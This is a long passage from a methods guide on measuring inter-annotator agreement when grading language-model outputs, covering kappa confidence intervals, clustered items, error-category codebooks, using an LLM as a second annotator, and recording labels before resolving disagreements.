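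The second case is plausible. The experts in the study by Huang and colleagues erred mainly by accepting false claims, and FrontierMath's early reviewers missed most of the faults in its problems. The group can't tell from the four counts which explanation is right, because the explanations differ over the answers that both physicists marked correct. To find out, the group could plant answers with known faults among the 200, or work through a sample of the agreed answers from first principles.

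Disagreement can also make errors look more common than they are. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items for which a rater considers more than one label reasonable but has to pick one. If both physicists thought either mark defensible on the same 60 answers and each tossed a coin, they would disagree on about 30 of them, or 15 percent of the set. Neither would be wrong, so the lower bound of 7.5 percent holds only for answers with one right mark. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone can't reveal how often raters find more than one label reasonable, unless the instructions cover such cases. A group can add a "maybe" option for these cases or ask annotators to tick every label that could reasonably apply.

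### Several responses to one question

So far, the calculations have treated the 200 answers as separate pieces of evidence. Suppose instead that they are five answers to each of 40 questions. If a question is ambiguous, the physicists may disagree on all five answers to it, and the group has then learned about one ambiguous question, not five. The value of kappa stays the same, but its confidence interval should be wider. A rough correction is

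> effective number of items = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

where *n* is the number of answers and *m* the number per question. The correlation *r* is 0 if disagreements fall independently and 1 if the answers to a question always stand or fall together. With *r* = 0.5, the 200 answers are worth about 67 independent ones, and the 95 percent interval around Table A's kappa of 0.70 grows from ±0.10 to ±0.17.

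The group rarely knows *r*, but a cluster bootstrap avoids the need to estimate it. A computer draws 40 questions at random from the 40, allowing repeats, keeps all five answers to every question drawn, and calculates kappa. It repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95 percent of the resulting kappas form the interval. *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments* resampled patients this way, keeping all the findings from each patient's scans. *Visible AI assistant outputs in psychosocial risk management* resampled whole conversations with AI assistants. Two kappas from the same items, such as one for correctness and one for refusals, are not independent either. *Comparing dependent kappa coefficients obtained on multilevel data* (Vanbelle, 2017) provides a method and free software for comparing them.

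Clustering sometimes has little effect on kappa. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, 54 patients contributed two lesions each, and recalculating kappa on the largest set of independent lesions lowered it by at most 0.011. This check is easy, but it shows only that the value is stable and doesn't provide a new confidence interval.

Clustering is easy to overlook. In the SalamahBench study, Abdelnasser and colleagues resampled each prompt together with its versions in all six varieties of Arabic when estimating the models' rates of unsafe responses, but resampled the 1,440 responses individually for kappa. If several of those responses answer versions of the same prompt, the kappa intervals are too narrow.

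Rare labels widen the interval too. When the same two experts identified the variety of Arabic in each response, almost every response was in the standard variety. They agreed on 98.1 percent, but the interval around their kappa of 0.419 runs from 0.231 to 0.590, even with 1,440 responses. For Table B, the full formula for kappa's sampling error gives ±0.19, about twice the figure for Table A. The simpler rule from earlier gives ±0.27, which is too wide.

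Guey and colleagues give no confidence interval for their kappa of 0.60. If all 62,093 responses were independent, it would be about ±0.02. But the responses come from 1,380 prompts, each put five times to each of nine models. If each annotator always gave all 45 responses to a prompt the same label, the interval would be about ±0.11. Even ±0.11 may be too narrow, because the prompts are translations and rewordings of questions about only 21 inventions and discoveries. The researchers accounted for this in their main analysis by grouping responses by invention, and they could have done the same for kappa.

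## Testing whether error categories can be applied consistently

Marking an answer correct or faulty takes one decision, but giving it an error category takes several. Before a physicist records "wrong physical law", they have to decide that the answer contains an error, find where it goes wrong, and decide what kind of mistake it is. If the answer contains two mistakes, or one mistake that fits two categories, they also have to choose which category to record. Two physicists can disagree at any of these steps, but a form with a single category field shows only that they chose different categories.

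### Whether, where, what kind and which one

Yeadon and colleagues gave their annotators an example in which step 2 of a solution gives a body's release height as 2R instead of the R stated in the question, and later steps use 2R. Step 7 contains a separate mistake about relative displacement, which determines the final number. Two physicists who noticed both errors might still label the solution differently, one recording a misread question and the other a mathematical mistake. The team's rule is to label the earliest false step, whether or not it affected the answer. Picking the mistake that affected the answer most would have required a further, less reliable judgement.

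Their pilot measured these judgements separately. The lead author marked nine solutions as worked examples and recorded a training video. Six annotators then independently read 18 other solutions.

| Judgement | Agreement between pairs of annotators |
|---|---|
| Is the final answer correct? | 0.930 |
| Does the solution contain an error? | 0.859 |
| Which step contains the first error? | 0.434 |
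| The same, counting neighbouring steps as a match | 0.643 |

Annotators who agreed that a solution was faulty often pointed to different steps. In about a fifth of the comparisons they chose neighbouring steps, so they may have seen the same mistake and disagreed only about where it began.

The pilot form also asked for an error type and a coherence rating. Annotators used two of the error types in 74.5 percent of their judgements and gave the same coherence rating in 92.2 percent. The team dropped both fields. Eighteen solutions are too few to show whether models mostly make two kinds of mistake, but a field that hardly varies adds little to a breakdown of errors.

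Locating an error is sometimes easier. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a study of 536 failures by teams of AI agents, all three annotators chose the same point of failure in 73.9 percent of cases. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined 150 software problems that coding tools had failed to fix. Pairs of annotators reached kappas of 0.72 to 0.77, both for the kind of failure and for the decisive step. Two of that study's four annotators had also written the first version of the codebook, and all four could propose changes to it while they worked, which probably raised their agreement. The separate actions in an agent's log may also be easier to tell apart than the steps of a derivation.

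### Which answers to count

Agreement on error categories should be measured only on the answers that both annotators called faulty. In Table A of the previous section, the two physicists agreed that 90 of the 200 answers were correct and 80 were faulty, and disagreed about the other 30. Suppose each had picked one of the four error categories at random for every answer they called faulty. Kappa calculated on all 200 answers, with "correct" as a fifth category, would still be 0.33, because the physicists agree fairly well about which answers are correct. On the 80 answers that both called faulty, kappa would be about zero.

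The group should also report the 30 answers it left out. They are probably harder than the rest, so agreement on the 80 may overstate how well the categories work on all faulty answers.

Now suppose the physicists did read the 80 answers and chose these categories:

| First physicist ↓ / second physicist → | Misread question | Wrong law | Mathematical mistake | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread question | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
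| Wrong law | 5 | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Mathematical mistake | 1 | 2 | 25 | 1 |
| Incomplete | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

The two annotators agree on 56 of the 80, or 70 percent, and kappa is 0.58. Agreement on individual categories, calculated as it was for "faulty" earlier, is 85 percent for mathematical mistakes but only 54 percent for misread questions. The group could reasonably publish the share of mathematical mistakes but should be much more careful with the share of misread questions.

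An overall agreement figure can hide categories that annotators rarely apply consistently. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), two language models classified the same 600 outputs and agreed on 71.3 percent. Agreement was 90.3 percent for "No Failure", but 7.7 percent for "Overcounting" (needless extra calculation after reaching the right answer) and zero for "Confidence Snowballing" (a small early error that spreads unnoticed). Two people had earlier reached a kappa of 0.906 with the same categories, so high overall agreement between one pair of annotators doesn't guarantee high agreement on every category or between every pair. Agreement tends to be lowest for rare categories. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports much lower agreement on rare translation errors than on common ones, among people as well as models.

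In *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), native speakers judged models' answers to riddles about their own cultures, and a second speaker relabelled 4,246 of the answers. Kappa was 0.80 for whether an answer was correct but only 0.31 for which of 13 types it belonged to. The latter rose to 0.41 when choosing different types with the same score counted as partial agreement. Some of the 13 types describe correct answers, so the kappas for type don't measure agreement on errors alone.

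One pair of error types that annotators confused was "hallucinated", meaning made up or irrelevant, and "right category, wrong entity". For example, the answer to a German riddle about the name of "the German 9/11" is *Schicksalstag* ("day of fate"), a name for 9 November. One model answered with the Reichstag fire of 1933, and the annotator chose "hallucinated". But the fire was a real and fateful event in German history, so another careful reader could have chosen "right category, wrong entity". Nguyen's team uses the types only to describe the results.

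### When several categories fit

In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) set out to measure Compositional Collapse, a mistake in which a model identifies a necessary part of a problem and then drops or misuses it. Twelve models solved school-level mathematics problems in eleven languages. Another model, the inspector, read the 2,316 usable transcripts and looked for evidence of each error category separately. A program then checked the categories in a fixed order, starting with Collapse, and assigned each failure the first one with evidence.

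Collapse was the most common label for all twelve models. But half of the 1,546 failures had evidence for more than one category, nearly always Collapse and Reasoning Drift, in which a solution starts well but a later error spreads through the rest. When Beesetty checked for Drift first, Drift became the most common label for eleven of the models. Across all six checking orders that could change the result, the share of failures labelled Collapse ranged from 26.4 to 76.4 percent.

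Collapse accounts for 76.4 percent of failures when it is checked first, because the category then includes every failure with any evidence of it, and its share falls to 26.4 percent when it is checked last and includes only failures with no evidence of another category. Publishing both figures would show readers how common the mistake is and how much it overlaps with others. Any figure in between mostly reflects the order of the checks.

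The same problem arises when people follow a written order of priority. In *Beyond the Keyword* (Ibrahim, Bessghaier and colleagues, 2026), two annotators sorted 1,000 Arabic social media posts containing a word for anxiety by purpose. If several categories fitted, humour took priority, then religion, advice, the writer's own feelings and public events, with a residual category last. A prayer about the writer's own anxiety therefore counted as religious. In the final labels, 22.0 percent of posts express personal anxiety, but the researchers point out that this is only a minimum for the share that contain such a feeling. An order of priority can make annotators more consistent while hiding cases of the category someone wants to count.

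The physicists could instead tick every category that applies and then mark one as the main one. In *Repair or Resample?*, annotators recorded both, and pairs agreed on the main category in 89.9 percent of cases but on the full set of categories in only 64.7 percent. The kappas, which correct for chance agreement, are much closer, at 0.622 and 0.574. One main category must have been so common that chance would produce about 73 percent agreement on it, whereas annotators rarely match on a full set by chance. Recording every category therefore reduced reliability less than it appears from the raw percentages.

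### One category, two sets of instructions

Beesetty also tested whether people would recognise Collapse in the same transcripts. Eleven native speakers, one for each language, read 179 of the transcripts. They judged whether the final answer was correct and, if it was wrong, whether the model had identified a key detail and then dropped or misused it. They saw neither the category's name nor the inspector's labels.

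The native speakers and the inspector agreed almost perfectly about which answers were wrong, with a kappa of 0.932. They agreed much less about Collapse, with a kappa of 0.093 on the 142 answers that the native speakers judged wrong. The inspector found Collapse in 56 transcripts where the native speaker did not, and the reverse happened in 14. Those 142 answers were selected using only the native speakers' verdicts, but requiring the inspector to judge them wrong too would hardly have changed the set, because the two verdicts almost always matched.

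A kappa of 0.093 might mean that nobody can apply the category consistently. To test this, Beesetty asked a different native speaker of each language to label the 142 transcripts blind. The second group answered "unclear" for 21 of them. On the other 121, kappa between the two groups was 0.659, while neither group's kappa with the inspector exceeded 0.094. Leaving out the unclear cases may overstate the agreement between the groups, since kappa drops to 0.467 if those cases count as Collapse, though it is 0.650 if they don't.

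Beesetty then gave the inspector model the instructions that the people had received, word for word. On the 106 transcripts where it and both groups gave a definite answer, its kappa with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636. Its kappa with its own earlier labels was only 0.197. The original instructions had differed in four ways:

- They covered details that the model "noticed or invented", not only ones it noticed.
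- They asked for evidence of every category in every transcript, which encourages a reader to find some.
- They contained no worked example.
- They told the inspector to judge against the reference answer.

The experiment changed all four at once, so it can't show which mattered most, but it does show that low agreement can come from the instructions even when the category itself is usable. Without the second group of people, Beesetty would have blamed the category for the low agreement. The people may have agreed partly because both groups saw the same worked example, in which a solution calculates a quantity and leaves it out of the last step, so they were all looking for something similar.

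Some of the disagreement came from faulty questions. The inspector found Collapse in 66.2 percent of the 142 failures and the first group of native speakers found it in 36.6 percent, a ratio of 1.81. Most of the excess came from one round of two problems, where the ratio was 4.18, compared with 1.17 in the other rounds. In that round, the English version says that Ibrahim's dogs each have "13 puppies with spots", but the Bengali and Chinese translations leave out the spots. The reference answer of 89 percent counts Ibrahim's 702 puppies as spotted. A model that reads the translation has no reason to count them, so it gets 11 percent.

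The inspector recorded Collapse in 27 of the 32 transcripts with this fault, while the two groups of people recorded it in 4 and 8. One of the second readers noted, unprompted, that the question never mentioned spots. The models had solved the question they were given, so no error category applied. Removing the whole round raises kappa between the inspector and the first group only to 0.180, so the bad translations explain most of the inspector's excess Collapse labels but little of the low agreement. A research group should still read the items where annotators disagree in one direction, because a wrong reference answer can look like a pattern in the model's mistakes.

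### Merging or removing a residual category

Most codebooks have a category for items that fit nowhere else. Ibrahim and colleagues called theirs "Not interpretable", but it also included advertisements and other readable posts. The rules for this category and for "Sociopolitical Anxiety" both mentioned news reports.

The two annotators agreed on 51.1 percent of the posts. At least one of them chose the residual category in 298 of the 489 disagreements, or 61 percent. The researchers recalculated kappa in two ways to see how much this category affected it.

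| Posts and categories counted | Posts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| All six categories | 1,000 | 0.378 |
| Residual merged with Sociopolitical Anxiety | 1,000 | 0.403 |
| Only posts that neither annotator put in the residual category | 513 | 0.514 |

Merging the two categories turns 93 disagreements into agreements and raises raw agreement to 60.4 percent. Kappa barely rises, because the merged category covers about half of all labels and annotators would often match on it by chance. In the physicists' table, merging "misread question" with "wrong law" would raise kappa from 0.58 to 0.78, since 14 of the 24 disagreements are between those two. A large rise like this suggests that annotators mostly disagree about one boundary, while the small rise in the Arabic study suggests that they had trouble with several.

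Removing the residual category raises agreement more, to 0.514, but it does so by dropping the posts that the annotators found hardest to place, after they had labelled them. Annotators using a better codebook would still have to label those posts, so 0.514 is not the agreement they would reach. Even on the remaining 513 posts, the annotators agreed only 63 percent of the time. Ibrahim's team presents both recalculations as ways to show where the annotators disagreed.

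Agreement on a residual category may also be unreliable. When the researchers reviewed the 189 posts that both annotators had called "Not interpretable", they kept that label for only 49 percent. They moved more than half of the others to Sociopolitical Anxiety under the rule about news reports. The researchers propose dividing the category into advertisements, readable posts on other subjects, posts with too little context and unreadable text. The physics group could similarly replace "other error" with "the question is faulty", "I can't tell what went wrong" and "a mistake the codebook doesn't cover", because these call for different responses.

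### Whether one annotator repeats their own labels

A second physicist is unlikely to match the first one's choice of category if the first would choose differently a month later. Rios, Fischer and Ebling (2026), in *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?*, tested whether annotators repeat their own choices. They used two professionals who write film descriptions for blind viewers, one in German and one in Italian. Each rated human and AI descriptions with up to five stars and marked any of 24 kinds of error. Thirty film clips, with 90 descriptions, appeared twice.

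The star ratings were fairly consistent, with kappas of 0.80 for the German annotator and 0.72 for the Italian one. The error labels were less so. Of all the errors an annotator ticked for a description on either occasion, on average only a little over half appeared on both. Kappa for individual categories ranged widely:

| Error category | Annotator | Kappa with their own earlier labels |
|---|---|---|
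| Wording copied from English | Italian | 0.66 |
| Wrong object | German | 0.63 |
| Ungrammatical or not fluent | Italian | 0.56 |
| Wrong action | German | 0.45 |
| Wrong action | Italian | 0.26 |
| Missing name | Italian | 0.19 |
| Gap in context | German | 0.04 |

A gap in context means that a description skips something the listener needs. In the codebook's example, Paul is talking in front of a car and then closes the door, with no mention of him getting in. Whether that confuses a listener is a matter of degree, whereas describing a book as a phone is clearly an error. These kappas are rough because some categories appeared only about 16 times across both readings. Still, both annotators were much more consistent between readings when rating how bad a description was than when identifying what was wrong with it.

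This check would take the physics group little work. The first physicist could relabel 30 faulty answers a few weeks later, in a new order and without seeing the old labels. If they often switch between "misread question" and "wrong law", the definitions are too vague for even one person to apply consistently. If the first physicist repeats their earlier choices but the second disagrees, the two are probably following different rules, and at least one of those rules is missing from the codebook.

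### Revising the codebook

Annotators need a shared codebook before they start labeling. For *TeXFix-Bench* (2026), two people described 168 document faults in their own words, one using 22 labels and the other 120. Even after the researchers sorted these labels into 18 categories, agreement between the two annotators (kappa) was only 0.34. Sometimes one annotator had named the symptom (an undefined command) and the other had named its cause (a missing software package).

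Once annotators share a codebook, the first step in revising it is to find the pairs of categories they confuse. In the physicists' table, the pair that stands out is misread questions and wrong laws. The next step is to read some of those answers and work out the cause. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, start with five examples of each common confusion and go up to ten if the cause is unclear. For each example, they decide whether the annotator broke a clear rule, the reference label is wrong or inconsistent, the rule is unclear, or the codebook's concept doesn't settle the case. They rewrite a rule only if it is unclear and keeps causing problems. They tested this procedure on language models applying published codebooks, but it would suit human annotators too.

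One of their codebooks sorts news reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve types. The model often labelled reports as assassinations when the reference label was "Other". The definition of assassination required a deliberate target, but a further note extended it to any report of a body found with bullet wounds or other marks of violence. Tai and Li changed the note to require some indication in the report that the victim was singled out. They also replaced the vague definition of "Other" with two conditions for using it.

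On 1,045 new reports, the F1 score for "Other" rose from 0.429 to 0.535. Nobody had edited the entry for riots, but its score also rose, from 0.725 to 0.771, because the old definition of "Other" had led the model to put some riots there. Tai and Li left another weak category alone because its reference labels were inconsistent, with nearly identical reports in different categories. New wording would only have taught the model to copy that inconsistency. The gains show that the model reproduces the existing labels better, and Tai and Li rightly say that having people apply both versions would be a stronger test.

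The physicists could adopt a new boundary rule under which they choose "misread question" only if the answer states something that contradicts the question, and "wrong law" otherwise. In the pendulum example from the first section, both would now choose "wrong law" unless the answer misstated the angle. Other rules would be equally defensible, but with this one the physicists can point to the words that justify their choice and don't have to guess why the model went wrong.

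*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) used rules of this kind for failures of AI agents. It also divided the label into four fields: who or what was responsible, the stage of the work, the ability involved and the specific type of failure, of which there were 65. For example, when a request to an outside service fails, the agent is responsible if it invented an argument, but not if the service was down. The stage and the ability are the same in both cases. When a fault spreads across stages, annotators record the stage where it entered if the evidence shows this, and otherwise the stage where it first became visible.

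In the pilot, kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because annotators interpreted the boundaries and the finer categories differently. The researchers rewrote the rules and froze the codebook. Later, a second annotator practised on separate items and then labelled a new set without seeing earlier labels or model output.

| Items | Who or what was responsible | Stage | Ability | Type of failure |
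|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 failures from the software site GitHub | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 80 failures from research papers | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

These are respectable kappas for a newcomer choosing among 65 types. We can't credit the whole rise from the pilot to the new rules, since practice and the change of items may also have helped. The second annotator also read 50 steps that contained no failure, but Li and colleagues report no figure for how well the annotators told failures from other steps, so the kappas measure agreement only on how to classify a failure.

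The last step is to retest on items that played no part in writing the rules, for the same reason that annotators train on separate items. *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of instructions given to AI coding agents, is a good example. The researchers used disagreements between two language models to improve a codebook, then excluded the 166 instructions they had examined and calculated kappa on the other 512. Kappa between the two models was 0.808. On a set of 55 instructions, a human researcher's kappa with the two models was 0.71 and 0.72.

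Using a new annotator makes the retest stricter. Tai and Li describe a codebook for classifying how politicians claim credit for the results of European summits. Its original coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and revision. Independent coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43, probably because it left out much of what the original coders knew.

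The retest also needs enough faulty answers. With 80 of them, the 95 percent interval around the physicists' kappa of 0.58 is about ±0.14, so a rise to 0.70 on 80 new answers could easily be due to chance. At the rate in Table A, the physicists would have to read about 200 new answers to find 80 that both call faulty. If the budget is too small for that, the group can test only the boundary it rewrote, using new answers that one physicist has put in either of the two categories, mixed with some others.

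If the physicists still confuse the two categories after a fair retest, the group can merge them and publish one figure for both. Developers would then be unable to tell whether the model misreads questions or misapplies physics, but they couldn't reliably tell from the separate figures either.

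## Using a language model as the second annotator

Reading 200 new answers to retest a codebook would take a physicist another 50 hours. A language model can label them in minutes, and Nahum and colleagues estimate that its labels cost 100 to 1,000 times less than a person's. A model can also label datasets too large for an expert. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* used one model to classify 30,000 outputs, which would take a physicist 7,500 hours at 15 minutes each.

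Models can also find errors that people have missed, as they did in FrontierMath. When the models used by Nahum's team were more than 95 percent confident in a label that contradicted the original label, the original was wrong over two thirds of the time. Those models were from 2023 and 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

### Annotator, screen or tie-breaker

How much independence a model needs depends on its job.

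| Use | What the model does | What its mistakes affect |
|---|---|---|
| Independent annotator | Labels every item, as a second physicist would | The agreement figure |
| Screen | Picks out items for people to reread | Which wrong labels people find |
| Tie-breaker | Chooses between two people's labels | The reference itself |

The model used as the second annotator should not be one of the models under test or closely related to one, and its prompt should not contain the first annotator's labels.

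Suppose 20 of the 200 physics answers are faulty and the first physicist marks all 20. An independent annotator model shares the tested model's misconception, so it accepts 8 of them. Raw agreement is still 96 percent, and kappa is 0.73. Readers would take these figures as support for the labels and might attribute the 8 disagreements to the physicist's strictness.

The first labels can also leak into the prompt. If the group uses some of the first physicist's marks as examples, or rewords the prompt until the model matches that physicist, the agreement partly measures how well the model imitates the physicist. Using several prompts also doesn't turn one model into several annotators. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, GPT-4's labels under four different prompts agreed with a kappa of 0.71, while the labels of four different models agreed with a kappa of 0.52. The agreement across prompts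 is more like that of one person relabelling their own items.

A screen only flags labels for a reader to check, so a false alarm wastes only the reader's time. But it misses any error that the screening model also makes, and a model that memorised a public dataset during training may repeat many of that dataset's errors. The resulting bias towards the screening models may be visible in the scores that Nahum's team gave nine models before and after the corrections. The seven models that gained were the screening models and others from the same families, and the two that lost were from other families. GPT-4 rose from third place to first, while DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model trained for the task, fell from second to eighth. Some of this change was probably deserved, because the two models that lost were trained on examples from the same datasets and may have learned the errors in them. Checking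 a sample of unflagged items would help to separate the two explanations.

A tie-breaker needs the most independence from the tested model because it decides every disputed answer. In Table A, the two physicists disagreed on 30 of the 200 answers. The tested model scores 45 percent if all 30 are faulty and 60 percent if all 30 are correct. If a language model breaks the ties and tends to accept the tested model's mistakes, it will push the score towards 60 percent, so a third physicist is a safer choice.

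Models with unrelated names can still be related through their training. The developers of Minerva-7B, the Italian model in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, trained it from scratch, but they taught it to follow instructions partly with examples that larger models had written, then tuned it to score well with a reward model based on Llama 3.1. A Llama model used to judge Minerva's answers might therefore share some of Minerva's preferences.

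### Testing whether a model can replace a person

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test for deciding whether a model's labels are good enough to use in place of a person's. It needs at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 randomly chosen items. Suppose physicists A, B and C and a model have all marked the same 100 answers. The test then works as follows:

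1. Leave out A. For each answer, count how many of the other two physicists agree with the model and how many agree with A.
2. Calculate the share of answers on which the model does at least as well as A, and the share on which A does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both shares.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than A's share minus a cost margin. The margin allows for the fact that a slightly worse annotator may be worth using if it is much cheaper.
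4. Repeat the comparison for B and C, and correct for running several tests.
5. Count the model's wins. It passes if it beats at least half of the humans, which here means two of the three.

For example, suppose the model and A give the same mark on 85 of 100 answers, which count as ties. On another 5, B and C split, so those are ties too. On the last 10, B and C both agree with A six times and with the model four times. Counting ties for both, the model's share is 94 percent and A's is 96 percent. The model can't win without a margin, but it wins easily with a margin of 0.20.

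The recommended margin rises with the humans' expertise, from 0.10 for crowd workers to 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.20 for experts. The test is most lenient towards models that replace experts because experts cost the most. If B and C sided with A 14 times and with the model 4 times, the model would still beat A under the expert margin, but not under the crowd-worker margin. That leniency may suit a company sorting customer reviews, but it is risky for a reference used to distinguish models whose scores differ by a few points.

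Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of the datasets at least one model passed with some version of the prompt. But the test would save the physics group no time. Two more physicists would have to mark 100 answers each, which would take 50 hours in total, the same time one second physicist would need to mark all 200. The test saves time only when there are many more answers to label afterwards.

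It also requires the same people to label many of the same items, which is often impractical. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, remove this requirement. Each item still needs at least three human labels, but they can come from anyone. A computer draws a random set of items, picks three human labels for each and calculates Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one label per item with the model's and recalculates alpha. After several hundred repetitions, the model passes if alpha falls by less than a set margin in at least 95 percent of the draws:

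> margin = 0.1 × (1 − alpha among humans)

If alpha among the physicists is 0.70, the margin is 0.03. The margin grows as human agreement falls, so when the humans barely agree, even random labels can pass the test. In simulations, random labels never passed when human alpha was above 0.1 but usually did when it was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

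Simulations also show how often the test reaches the right decision, because the true labels are known. With 200 items and four possible labels, 98 percent of the models that were more accurate than the humans passed, compared with about 1 percent of the less accurate ones. With only two labels, as in right-or-wrong marking, only 82 percent of the more accurate models passed.

One real dataset, of images with known labels, allowed a similar check. Of 45 combinations of model and prompt, 9 were at least as accurate as the average human. Eight of those passed, and none of the other 36 did. Most datasets have no known labels, and the choice of test can greatly affect the results on them. The old and new tests had the same result in only 68 of 94 cases. On a dataset about irony, nine models passed the new test and none passed the old one.

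Across 20 datasets, models passed the new test in 71 of 201 cases with a standard prompt, and in 95 with each model's best prompt. The second figure is slightly inflated, because a model with up to five attempts has more chances to pass by luck. Results also varied widely between tasks. All the models passed on one dataset and none passed on another where human alpha was 0.90, so a pass on one task is weak evidence that a model will pass on another.

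### When people and the model share a bias

Omar and colleagues also simulated annotators who tend to make the same mistakes. For each item they chose one wrong label in advance, and when annotators made a mistake, they picked that label at least half the time. In one version both the humans and the model had this bias, and in the other only the humans did.

| Who has the bias | Test | Worse models that pass | Better models that pass |
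|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and model | AltRA-Test | 2% | 100% |
| Humans and model | Alternative annotator test | 1% | 98% |
| Humans only | AltRA-Test | 2% | 91% |
| Humans only | Alternative annotator test | 18% | 90% |

When only the humans are biased, some better models fail because they don't repeat the humans' mistakes. The older test, used here with its strictest recommended margin, also accepts many more of the worse models. The new test handles both cases well.

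This result offers limited reassurance because the simulated bias affects which wrong label an annotator picks, but each annotator still errs on a separate random set of items. A worse model therefore makes many errors on items that the humans label correctly, and the test detects them. In practice, errors tend to fall on the same hard questions. If all three physicists and the model accept the same 10 faulty answers, the older test counts 10 ties and the newer one counts 10 unanimous panels, both of which help the model pass. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that a model shares with the human annotators.

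### How models use scales and error categories

A language model can agree well with people on a simple distinction and still use a finer scale differently. In the Minerva-7B study, the researchers altered the model's internal calculations to stop it repeating a falsehood. Annotators then compared its new answers with the old ones, using five labels that included "corrected", "unchanged" and "degraded". One of the two original annotators, a language model, used only three of the labels in 50 judgements and never chose "degraded". The researchers replaced it with a person. Of the two people who annotated the final round, one used four labels and the other used all five.

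| Scale | Kappa, person and model | Kappa, two people |
|---|---|---|
| Five labels | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Corrected or not | 0.76 | 0.68 |

One paragraph of the paper gives the new five-label kappa as 0.45, but the abstract and the table of annotation results both give 0.54.

Neither change is strong evidence, because the kappas come from 25 answers and the 95 percent intervals around the new ones are nearly ±0.3. The researchers also renamed a confusing label after the first round, which may account for some of the rise. The missing label is more informative, because an annotator that never chooses "degraded" can't find answers that the intervention made worse. According to the final annotation, there were 3 of these among the 25. The simpler scale would not have exposed the problem, because on that scale the model agreed with a person better than two people agreed with each other. The main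 result didn't depend on the replacement, since both rounds found 11 corrected answers.

The quantization study shows a wider gap. It tested whether quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, changes how models reason. The researchers used Llama-3.3-70B to sort the 30,000 outputs into six categories. Two people agreed with a kappa of 0.906 on 300 of these outputs, and Llama and a second model agreed on 71.3 percent of a different 600.

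The models' pattern of agreement is closer to the reverse of the people's, although the paper presents the two patterns as the same. All 21 disagreements between the people were about whether a correct answer showed enough of its reasoning, and the models agreed on more than 80 percent of the outputs in both categories involved. The people agreed perfectly on "Confidence Snowballing" and "Overcounting", but the models agreed on none of the 36 outputs in the first and 1 of the 13 in the second. At least two people can evidently use these categories, so the models' low agreement may be due to the models themselves or, as with Beesetty's inspector, to their instructions.

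The researchers argue that two models can agree because they share a blind spot, and that only people can check for this. But they don't report how well the people's labels agreed with Llama's. Llama had already labelled the same 300 outputs, so this comparison would have needed no new labels. Without it, the 0.906 supports the categories, but it doesn't show that Llama applies them correctly.

This matters for the main finding. After quantization, the share of wrong answers that skipped steps rose from 44 to 78 percent in the smallest model, Llama 3.2-3B, while the share with Confidence Snowballing fell from 15.8 to 0.2 percent. The two models never assigned Confidence Snowballing to the same output, and the paper rightly calls the fall only suggestive. The rise is better supported, with 80.6 percent agreement, but the judge and the tested model are both Llama models. Having people relabel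 some of these outputs would show whether the shared model family matters.

### Reporting agreement with a model

Researchers should call agreement between a person and a model "human-model agreement", because readers will assume that "inter-annotator agreement" refers to people. They should report it alongside the agreement between two people on the same items. The abstract of the quantization study gives the kappa of 0.906 in the same sentence as the 30,000 classified outputs, so a hurried reader could easily conclude that people had checked the model's labels.

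The physics group could have a model mark all 200 answers and ask the second physicist to mark a random 60, which would take 15 hours instead of 50. With invented results, the report might look like this:

| Annotators compared | Answers | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second physicist | 60 | 85% | 0.70 |
| First physicist and model | The same 60 | 88% | 0.77 |
| Second physicist and model | The same 60 | 83% | 0.67 |
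| First physicist and model | All 200 | 87% | 0.74 |

With 60 answers, the interval around a kappa of 0.70 is about ±0.18, so the first three rows don't show that the model is better or worse than the second physicist. They do show that the two aren't obviously different, which makes the last row more useful. The group should report separate figures for each error category, the model's version and prompt, whether the prompt included the official solutions, and which tested models, if any, are from the same family. If it runs a replacement test, it should also report the margin and the level of human agreement.

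The three comparisons on the same 60 answers also help to decide which ones to reread. In this example, only the second physicist's mark differs on 6 answers, only the model's on 4 and only the first physicist's on 3. Those last 3 are a good place to start looking for errors in the reference, because the second physicist and the model both gave a different mark without seeing the first physicist's.

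## Settling disagreements and correcting the reference

After a blind second reading, the research group has two sets of labels that differ on some items. In Table A, the two physicists disagree about 30 of the 200 answers, and someone has to decide which mark the reference will use for each of those 30.

### Freezing both sets of labels

Before anyone discusses an item, the group should save both sets of labels in a file that nobody edits again, and calculate agreement from it. Annotators tend to fix their "obvious" slips once they start talking, and after they have settled every disagreement, agreement is 100 percent regardless of how often they first agreed.

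Halil, Sitnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, tested commercial software that looks for strokes in head scans. Two radiologists read each of 1,419 scans without seeing each other's reading or the software's output, then settled their disagreements together. The design was sound, but the dataset kept only the final diagnosis, when two more columns could have held each radiologist's initial reading. As a result, the researchers could not calculate kappa or even raw agreement when they wanted to know how reliable the radiologists had been.

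In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), annotators answered three yes-or-no questions about each of 120 tasks carried out by AI agents. They disagreed on 80 of the 360 judgements. The researchers settled these in a meeting and wrote a justification for each decision. They published the original labels alongside the final ones, so readers can recalculate the agreement.

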